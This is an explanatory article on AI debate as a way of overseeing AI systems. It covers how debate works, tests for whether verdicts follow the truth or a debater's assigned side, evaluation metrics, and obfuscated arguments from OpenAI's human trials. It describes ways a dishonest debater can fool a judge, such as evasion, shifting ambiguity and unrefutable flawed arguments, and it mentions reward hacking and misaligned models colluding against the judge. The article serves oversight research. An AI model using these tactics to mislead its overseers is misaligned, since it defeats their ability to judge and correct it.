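# Side-dependent verdicts in AI debate as evidence that debate oversight is failing

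## How AI debate works and why the truthful side is expected to win

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks a winner. The aim is to get correct verdicts on questions that the judge could not answer alone. Debate only works if being right helps a debater win. If the verdict goes to whoever spoke last or sounded most confident, the judge learns nothing about the question.

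### The supervision problem

Developers train chatbots partly on feedback. A person scores the system's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This works poorly when the person can't tell good work from bad. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led one of the main debate experiments, gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments for graders who do not understand the science. The graders will then reward reports that look right. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the search for ways to give feedback that stays accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

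Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), a paper they wrote at OpenAI. They start with tasks that are progressively harder for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can't do others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when a machine does them well. For harder tasks, a person can't judge even the finished result, because its flaws are too subtle to spot. A second AI could point the flaws out, but its criticisms might be wrong too, so they also need to be criticised, and so on. In a debate, two equally able systems therefore attack each other's points until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle. OpenAI's public summary, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares this to expert witnesses arguing in front of a jury.

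### One debate, step by step

In the original game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. A judge who stopped there would probably side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

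The agents follow one line of dispute through an enormous tree of possible arguments instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, and an agent that abandons its line ("no, Hawaii!") loses. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described the logic in an interview with Filan (2021). One debater's answer rests on a tree of supporting claims, and the other debater searches that tree for a faulty one. If a capable opponent picks the most doubtful branch, follows it to the end and finds nothing wrong, the judge has some reason to trust the branches that nobody examined.

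In the 2018 version, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that researchers can count how often the correct side wins. In another common format, a proposer offers a single answer and a critic attacks it.

The verdict then becomes a reward. In the proposer-and-critic set-up of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a judge model votes eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes accept the proposer's solution, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model does the scoring that people would otherwise do.)

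### The honesty premise

Everything rests on one claim, which Irving and colleagues put in a line: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

The intuition is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. "AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a photograph that both debaters can see and the judge can't. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing that it shows a dog, so he has to explain the green some other way and says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie, and each lie has to fit more of the picture than the last. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge.

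If the premise holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning a state where neither agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. They also hope that training could find such a state approximately, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained without debate. None of this has been proved for human judges, and Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical matter that could hold in one setting and fail in another.

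They also saw early on that a verdict could depend on something other than the truth. A judge may cling to a false belief held before the debate. If one debater is much stronger, it may get away with lies that the other can't refute, so they suggest using copies of the same model. Speaking first or second may also be an advantage. To offset this, they suggest remedies including simultaneous statements, playing each debate twice with the order reversed, and giving one side extra points, as the second player gets in Go.

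### The result from complexity theory

The best theoretical support for debate comes from replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. By checking a single system's answers, such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With a debate of polynomially many turns and optimal play on both sides, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs.

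Alice can guarantee a win in a debate with one statement and one reply if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning there is a statement x she can make such that the judge H accepts her side of question q whatever reply y Bob gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀), so longer debates can settle harder problems.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check a calculation it could not do itself. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two figures is false too, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about forty halvings, they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Because Bob can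 trace any false total to a false claim the judge can check, Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the outset.

This is a strong result, but it depends heavily on the assumption of optimal play. Bob always picks the right half because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out this assumption in the original definition and looks for protocols in which the honest debater can win using only polynomial time. Without such a protocol, a real debater may know that a conclusion is false and still fail to find the faulty step, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. The judge in the theorem is also a fixed procedure that never tires and isn't swayed by confident prose. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results only analogies. The results show that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck, but leave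 open whether people or language models are good enough judges for that to matter.

### Debate for one decision and debate for training

The original proposal for AI debate mainly uses debates to produce rewards during training. Training adjusts the model using thousands of verdicts, and once the model is in use, it can state its answer without a debate. People often picture AI debate differently, as someone with a hard question having two models argue, reading the transcript and acting on the verdict.

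Barnes told Filan that a debate on its own gives no particular reason to believe the winner. The transcript is evidence only if the losing side played well and raised the criticisms that mattered. Training is supposed to ensure this, because a debater that overlooks good criticisms loses, and training then changes it.

The harm from a misleading argument depends on whether debate is used for a single verdict or for training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe a scheme that keeps only the proposer's first answer after training. They want the critic to argue as hard as it can, like a highly motivated defence attorney, whether or not the solution has a flaw, and they accept that it may lie. When someone relies on a single verdict, a critic that talks the judge out of a correct answer causes a wrong decision. In training,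 the harm depends on the pattern across many debates. The reward can still favour correct solutions if they survive criticism more often than incorrect ones. But if the critic always wins, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward, so the proposer can't learn from it.

Both uses need debaters that are really trying to beat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, and they see training as a way to stop that disposition from forming. An experiment with fixed models can therefore show how a judge responds to the arguments those models happen to make, but only indirectly what they would learn to argue if winning were rewarded.

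### Two ways to imitate an outmatched judge

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so experimenters can't score verdicts on them. Researchers instead test it on questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage.

One way to give the debaters an advantage over the judge is to hide information from the judge. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their small test, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and each claimed it was a different digit. They took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier, which had to choose between the two claims.

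The standard language version uses *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test with 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The question writers read each text in full. Pang and colleagues then gave every question to two groups of checkers, one with unlimited time and one with about 45 seconds to skim the text. The HARD subset consists of the questions that the untimed group got right and most of the timed group got wrong.

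Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned these questions into debates between people. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine, so a full round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. Because the stories are fiction, outside knowledge was almost no help, so in 91% of the debates the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

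In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar game with language models as debaters. Each game had three rounds of 150 words per debater, and software checked each quotation against the text.

Hiding the story from the judge makes the experiment clean but rather favorable to debate. A judge who knows nothing about the story learns from almost any genuine quotation, so debate can help simply by showing the judge parts of the text. The quotations also give the two sides some common ground, which a dispute about a mathematical proof or a policy forecast may not have. Michael and colleagues concede that their results may not carry over to cases where the gap between debaters and judge is in reasoning skill rather than access to the text.

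The alternative is to use a less capable judge and let it see everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this with questions in mathematics, logic and science, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and weaker models such as GPT-3.5 as judges. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, since the judge has the whole question and still can't work it out reliably. It is also a harder test, because the judge can often make some progress alone and debate has to improve on that. The capability gap must also be chosen carefully, since a judge that is too weak may be unable to follow the arguments, and one as strong as the debaters no longer represents a supervisor less capable than the models it oversees.

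### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Judges who do well after a debate might have done just as well after talking to one expert. To check, Michael and colleagues introduced a baseline they call consultancy. A single consultant argues for one of two answers, the judge asks questions, and nobody argues back. The consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could see as much argument per round as in a debate.

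They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's scores described above. If the people scoring can't separate true answers from false ones, a model learns to sound truthful, and a consultant arguing for a falsehood does this deliberately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also likens the format to ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

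But consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat. In half of its sessions nobody argues for the correct answer, whereas in a debate with assigned sides somebody always does. Real assistants are also wrong less than half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let Gemini 1.5 Pro choose its own answer in 2024, it chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. They therefore added "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, and measured how well the judge did without help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also compares debate with a consultant that isn't forced to defend a wrong answer. If a debate scheme beats only a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time, the result shows that an opponent helps against that kind of consultant, but the scheme may still be worse than letting the judge answer alone.

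Three kinds of result would suggest that the honesty premise is failing. Verdicts may depend on a debater's assigned side, speaking position or style, regardless of which answer is true. An honest debater may be unable to refute a false argument, even though it can identify the conclusion as wrong. And judges may not become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive.

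## How to test whether verdicts follow the truth or the assigned side

Most debate experiments report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Accuracy doesn't show why the correct answer won. It may have won because it was true, because the better debater defended it, because it came first in the transcript, or because the judge already believed it before the debate. Researchers can separate these explanations with a swap test, in which they run the same question again with one feature exchanged between the two sides and check whether the verdict moves with that feature.

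### What a verdict can follow

If a debate works, the judge favors the correct answer even when the debaters' sides or other parts of the setup are swapped. Each debater then wins more often when defending the correct answer than when defending the incorrect one, and the size of that difference is its truth advantage. A large truth advantage is normally a good sign, but it can also come from debaters that lie badly. Khan and colleagues found that chat models, which developers train to be honest, often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. If a debater always conceded in that position, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the result wouldn't show how the judge copes with a model that is willing to lie. Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to tune debaters to win from both sides rather than to raise judge accuracy, and to give both debaters the same instructions.

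The verdict may instead follow the more persuasive debater. Researchers test this by having the two debaters swap answers and argue the question again. Some effect of skill is unavoidable, because a judge who relies on the debaters for evidence will do worse when the honest one misses the best evidence. The effect becomes a warning sign if the more skilled debater usually wins even with the wrong answer.

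Judges usually see the two answers labelled A and B, and the label should not affect the verdict. Khan and colleagues show the judge each finished transcript twice, swapping the positions of the answers and the debaters' speeches the second time. The wording stays the same, so a changed verdict suggests that the order influenced the judge. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues instead generated a new debate for the reversed order, so the verdict could also change because the debaters argued differently. Reordering a finished transcript is the cleaner test of the judge, but it can't measure the advantage of speaking last. When debaters take turns, the second can answer the first's closing argument without facing a reply. Measuring that advantage requires a new debate with the speaking order reversed.

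Answer order can also distort measured accuracy. If the correct answer always comes first, a judge who favors first answers looks more accurate than they are. Kenton and colleagues learned that Khan and colleagues had used this arrangement whenever they showed judges only one order. Placing the correct answer at random removes this distortion from the average, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that this was enough because judging both orders didn't significantly change mean accuracy. Random placement is fine for estimating accuracy, but it won't expose a judge who always picks A. That judge scores 50% in each order and reverses the verdict on every question when the answers are swapped, so it is worth counting the reversed verdicts too.

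Some verdicts flip by chance, because a language model that picks its words partly at random can give two different verdicts on the same transcript. The number of flips after a swap therefore means little unless we also know how many occur when the same debate is rerun without a swap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which concerns changes in model behaviour generally, includes a null test of this kind that compares two samples from the same model.

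Debates between a proposer and a critic need a different test, because there is only one answer, so the debaters can't swap. The proposer may win often because it is usually right, so the test is whether the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares the judge's verdicts on the proposer's answer alone with its verdicts after a critic's opening statement. In a pairing of two Qwen models, the critic cut acceptance of wrong answers by 35 points and barely changed acceptance of right answers (up 1.8 points), as a useful critic should. In a pairing of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, acceptance rose by 4.5 points for wrong answers and 0.9 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A critic that only made the judge more suspicious would lower both figures by about the same amount. Early versions of the 2026 training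 experiment by Kenton and colleagues produced an extreme case, in which a critic with no word limit won on almost all prompts.

The judge may also keep the answer it favoured before the debate. To test for this, researchers can record that answer, then compare debates in which the judge began right with those in which it began wrong. They can also vary the judge's initial belief, for example by giving judge models personas with different opinions, as in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025). Some persistence is reasonable, because a judge with good grounds for a belief should demand strong arguments before dropping it. It is a bad sign if the judge keeps its mistaken beliefs after debate as often as its correct ones.

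Style can be tested in much the same way as position, except that the experimenter has to add it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment that adds a persuasive device sometimes to the true side and sometimes to the false one. If verdicts shift towards whichever side has the device, a preference for the truth can't explain the shift.

### A worked example

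Suppose a strong and a weak debater argue 100 questions twice each, swapping answers the second time, and two judges read all 200 debates. The first, a swayed judge, picks the true answer 90% of the time when the strong debater defends it and 40% of the time when the weak one does. The second, a steady judge, picks the true answer 65% of the time whoever defends it.

| | Truth wins when the strong debater defends it | Truth wins when the weak debater defends it | Judge accuracy | Strong debater's average win rate |
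|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed judge | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| Steady judge | 65% | 65% | 65% | 50% |

The last column averages the strong debater's win rates from both sides. With the swayed judge, it wins 90% of debates when it is right and 60% when it is wrong and the weak debater defends the truth, for an average of 75%. With the steady judge, the figures are 65% and 35%, which average 50%, so its greater skill gives it no advantage.

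The two judges have the same accuracy because accuracy reflects only the effect of truth. Being right raises each debater's win rate by 30 points with either judge. With the swayed judge, the strong debater's rate rises from 60% to 90% and the weak debater's from 10% to 40%. Calculating the 50-point gap between the two debaters when each is right (90% against 40%) requires a record of who defended which side.

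Because each question in the example is debated twice, with the debaters swapping sides, the results also give a minimum for how often the swayed judge followed the debater. The true answer won 90 debates when the strong debater defended it and only 40, worse than a coin toss, when the weak debater did. So on at least 50 of the 100 questions, the true answer won only when the strong debater defended it, which means the judge sided with the strong debater both times.

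### Win rates and Elo ratings

Khan and colleagues built the exchange of answers into their measure of persuasiveness. They count the share of questions on which the judge picks debater 1's answer (w₁), have the debaters exchange answers, and count again (w₁′):

average win rate of debater 1 = ½ × (w₁ + w₁′)

Debater 1 is more persuasive than Debater 2 if this score exceeds ½. The debaters swap sides because some answers are easier to defend than others, and a debater given an easy set could otherwise score well. The measure doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it also works on questions without an answer key.

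To rank many debaters, they convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If E₁ and E₂ are the ratings of two debaters, then:

average win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two debaters' ratings, so equal ratings predict 50%. The ratings are chosen to bring the predicted win rates as close as possible to the observed ones. Not every pair of debaters has to meet, which saves many matches. Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters from 40 pairings, using a tournament that matches players of similar standing.

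With an answer key, they can go further and treat each debater as two players, one that always defends correct answers and one that always defends incorrect ones. Write C₁ for debater 1's rating on correct answers and I₂ for debater 2's rating on incorrect answers. Then:

win rate of debater 1 when it has the correct answers = 1 / (1 + 10^((I₂ − C₁)/400))

A debater's truth advantage is its Elo rating when arguing for the correct answer minus its rating when arguing for an incorrect one. Suppose this is 200 points. In self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself, the judge then picks the correct answer 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) of the time, or about 76%. If the dishonest debater is a stronger model, rated 200 points higher on either side, its extra skill cancels the truth advantage and accuracy falls to 50%. If it is 400 points stronger, accuracy falls to 24%. If the honest debater is instead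 200 points stronger, accuracy is 91%.

The same arithmetic suggests that the swayed judge might be the better supervisor despite the gap between its results, provided that the debaters really are equally matched. If both debaters in the worked example have the same truth advantage, and the strong one has the same lead whichever side it argues, then results of 90% and 40% imply a truth advantage of about 156 points and a lead of about 226. In self-play, where neither debater has a lead, the swayed judge's accuracy would be about 71%. The steady judge's 65% implies a truth advantage of only 108 points, and its accuracy in self-play stays at 65%. The swayed judge responds more to good arguing of every kind, including good arguing for the truth. Khan and colleagues similarly found that their more capable judges spread the debaters' ratings more widely and were also more accurate.

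This argument assumes that skill and truth add on the Elo scale, which may not hold for real debaters. A single rating also loses information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point about leaderboards that reduce many pairwise comparisons to one number per model. For example, a debater might beat one opponent with a trick that fails against all the others, and a single rating would not show this. Ratings from different papers aren't directly comparable either. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues divided rating differences by 500, while Khan and colleagues divided by 400, so a 200-point advantage means about 72% accuracy on Kenton's scale and 76% on Khan's.

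### When the proposer is usually right

When a judge chooses between two answers in random order, a useless judge scores about 50%, so the failure is obvious. In a proposer-and-critic debate, a useless judge can still score well. If the proposer is right on 75 of 100 questions and the judge accepts every answer, the judge is 75% accurate. But its verdicts carry no information, because it would have accepted any answer regardless of the criticism.

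The Matthews correlation coefficient detects whether a judge's verdicts follow the truth or the assigned side. It uses four counts: right answers the judge accepts (true positives, TP), wrong answers it accepts (false positives, FP), right answers it rejects (false negatives, FN) and wrong answers it rejects (true negatives, TN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

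A value of +1 means every verdict is correct, −1 means every verdict is wrong, and a value near 0 means the judge may as well be guessing. For the judge that accepts everything, TN and FN are both zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *TRIAGE*, a review of measures for clinical AI, warns that the coefficient can be undefined in such cases, and researchers usually set it to 0. The formula does work for a judge that accepts 80 of the 100 answers at random, which on average means 60 of the 75 right ones and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. The numerator is then 60 × 5 − 20 × 15 = 0, so the coefficient is 0, although accuracy is still 65%, as high as in the worked example.

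A judge that accepts 60 of the 75 right answers but only 10 of the 25 wrong ones has an accuracy of 75%, the same as a judge that accepts everything, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.38. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC because it is high only when the classifier does well on all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), while accuracy can be misleadingly high when one kind of case is much more common.

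Kenton and colleagues adopted the coefficient for their 2026 training experiment. A proposer may learn to get the judge to accept everything, or a critic may learn to get it to reject everything, and the coefficient falls towards 0 in both cases. They define reward hacking as a decline in the coefficient during training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* addresses the same problem with macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for right answers, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and the matching score for wrong answers. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.86 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43, while the judge with a coefficient of 0.38 has a macro-F1 of 0.69. Neither measure shows why a judge erred. A mediocre coefficient could come from hard questions or from the judge favoring long speeches, and telling which requires a swap test.

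### What a model gains by being right

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to judge accuracy more fundamentally. If the purpose of debate is to train models, they argue, the important question is whether a model earns more by telling the truth. Their agent score difference (ASD) measures that:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the model argue for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29 (in natural logarithms). Because the difference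 is positive, the model still does slightly better by telling the truth, even though this judge often believes lies.

A hypothetical procedure called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it, shows how accuracy can mislead. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose which answer to argue for on some school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. Under OpenTrust, the judge would therefore be over 90% accurate without checking any answers. The agent score difference would be zero, because the judge would believe a lie as fully as the truth.

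In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, p(false) is always 1 − p(true), since both runs produce the same transcript. The agent score difference then only restates the judge's confidence in the true answer. It is more useful for consultancy and other one-sided formats, and for debates between unequal models. Treating the win rates in the worked example as probabilities gives the strong debater a score difference of 0.41 with the swayed judge and 0.62 with the steady one. By this measure, the swayed judge gives the debater less reason to be honest. But if the debater's reward is its win rate, it gains 30 points by being right with either judge, so the conclusion depends partly on the scoring rule.

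The measure can also isolate the judge's prior belief. If the judge answers without hearing anyone, a model can score well only by siding with what the judge already believes. Sudhir and colleagues ran this baseline on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a version of the score based on squared errors, which has a maximum of 2. The judge alone scored 1.24. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. So most of the incentive for honesty in these debates came from the judge's prior belief, which isn't surprising with problems this easy, and listening to a lone consultant removed most of that incentive.

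The experiment was small, and it used models that lied because they were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. A model that deceives without being told to might be better at it. Sudhir and colleagues point out that an average can hide rare disasters, and suggest also looking at the questions with the worst scores.

### How many debates a test needs

Small experiments will miss many of these effects. *Statistical primer*, a guide to choosing sample sizes, gives a formula for the number of cases n needed in each of two conditions to tell a proportion p₁ from a proportion p₂, where p̄ is their average:

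n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell 75% accuracy from 65%, the formula gives 329 debates per condition (a simpler approximation gives 326), or about 650 in all. Telling 75% from 70% requires about 1,250 per condition, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of debates needed. With only 100 debates per condition, the smallest difference an experiment can reliably detect is about 75% against 56%.

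By contrast, about 14 debates under each assignment of sides would be enough to detect the 50-point gap in the worked example. Swapping the sides can therefore reveal a strong dependence on the debater with few debates.

Using the same questions in both conditions usually reduces the number of debates needed, because hard questions lower accuracy in both. It doesn't help if the results in the two conditions are unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question when comparing two models, and the same applies to two debate conditions. Suppose the judge is right only in the first condition on 15% of questions and only in the second on 5%, and the verdicts agree on the remaining 80%. About 155 questions, or 310 debates, are then enough to detect the 10-point difference, compared with about 650 debates if each condition used different questions.

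Repeating each judgement also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question can therefore let a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller.

Repeated debates on one question aren't independent evidence, and treating them as independent makes the error bars too narrow. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues averaged the two answer orders for each question before calculating error bars. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* resamples whole problems for the same reason. On a set of 976 programming problems, it found no significant difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy for two pairs of models. Even with that many problems, the smallest effects the test could reliably detect were about 3 and 5 points for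 the two pairs, so the result shows only that any benefit was smaller than that.

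## Obfuscated arguments: theory, human trials and proposed remedies

An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where the error is. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020 while trying to make debate work between people, and found no fix. Theorists have since designed debate rules that avoid it for some kinds of argument.

### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

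In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that their team at OpenAI staged in the second half of 2019 between human experts in front of lay judges. The experts stood in for highly capable AI systems. One argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level in a container when a floating ice cube with a big air pocket inside it melts.

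The team had also tried debates about a text hidden from the judge, but chose physics because it requires the judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

At first the debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to paid online workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had read nothing, or only one side's explanation. The workers rushed, so the team used better judges and let them question the debaters. The debates still failed too often, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

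Barnes and colleagues therefore dropped the statistical comparison and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They reasoned that debate can be trusted only if honesty has a clear and systematic advantage, and that a large advantage is much quicker to check for than a small improvement over a baseline. They then ran debates, looked for a way the dishonest side could win, changed the rules and started again. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the screening test for the later judges, who had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

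Most of this testing took place inside the team. It produced a list of ways debate can fail, with worked examples, but little evidence of how often each would occur.

### Evasion and ambiguity

The dishonest debaters soon learned not to answer questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied through the iceberg. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and asked a question of its own. The judge couldn't keep track of which points were still open.

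To prevent this, the team made the debates recursive. In each round, both debaters gave two to four short supporting claims and objected to each other's claims. The next round covered only one disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue.

Narrow disputes made ambiguity more useful to a dishonest debater. Suppose a debater argues that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water therefore spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, but the spill follows only if the term includes the air. The debater can use whichever meaning suits the step under attack, and the opponent has little room in 250 characters to explain the trick to a lay judge.

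The remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the last step of the argument. If it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Copying a debater is easy with AI models and impossible with people, so the team approximated it by rewinding the debate when a debater gave an unexpected answer.

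In theory, cross-examination also extends debate between debaters with unlimited computing power from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. But the dishonest debater can still win if the honest one has no idea which part of the argument to ask about.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes came across a case of this while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that one pipe would have higher pressure and squirt further. She was fairly certain this second argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

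By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could do something similar on every physics question they had been studying. They call such an argument obfuscated. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, and three further conditions hold:

- A small number of flawed steps make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that no simple way of searching it is likely to turn up a flaw.
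- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their example is the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes, a kind of number used in cryptography. Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of a number like this one. The honest debater reports that a primality test shows the number is composite, and supports this with a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is never wrong when it identifies a number as composite.

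The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims, in two steps, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one step must be false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which, since anyone who could reliably identify the false step for one X after another could factor the number. The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but that it is hard to tell which.

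Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look quite different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring. The opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that there is none, while a failure to find a factor would be almost no evidence that none exists. They use the example because it is simple. They regard the physics arguments as the real problem because the dishonest version there is much harder to tell from an honest one.

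### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. If the debaters and judge examine 20 steps chosen at random, they have a 2% chance of finding the false one. They would have to examine 500 to have a 50% chance. A recursive debate is even less likely to find it, because it follows a single path. Narrowing 1,000 steps to one takes about ten halvings, and a debater who guesses at each halving reaches the false step about once in 1,000 debates.

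A judge who finds no error therefore learns very little. An honest argument always passes a check of 20 steps, and the obfuscated one passes 98% of the time. A judge who began 50% confident that the argument was honest should move to 1/(1 + 0.98), or about 50.5%. A clean check would be stronger evidence if a false argument had to contain many mistakes. With 100 false steps among the 1,000, a check of 20 finds at least one about 88% of the time, so a clean check would take the same judge from 50% to about 89%.

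In both cases the judge sees a long argument, with one debater saying the risk of a flaw is low enough to trust it and the other saying the risk is too high. The judge can't identify the dishonest argument by its length, because honest explanations for lay people also grow long. Barnes and Christiano drew partial diagrams of two honest physics arguments, and each diagram had around 30 claims while covering less than half of its argument. At the ends of the branches, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities was about 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

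It also doesn't help much to ask whether an argument reflects how the debater really came to a belief, because an expert may know the answer from long practice and have to build a different, longer argument for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check at every step.

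One reader of the post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of the suspicious kind. The reply called this the obvious next step but expressed doubt that it would work, because the expert's suspicion may rest only on having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach will get messy. The main gap in the evidence is that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The trials show that skilled debaters in one subject could produce arguments that stumped their own side, but they don't show how common such arguments would be elsewhere, or whether AI models would be better at finding the flaws.

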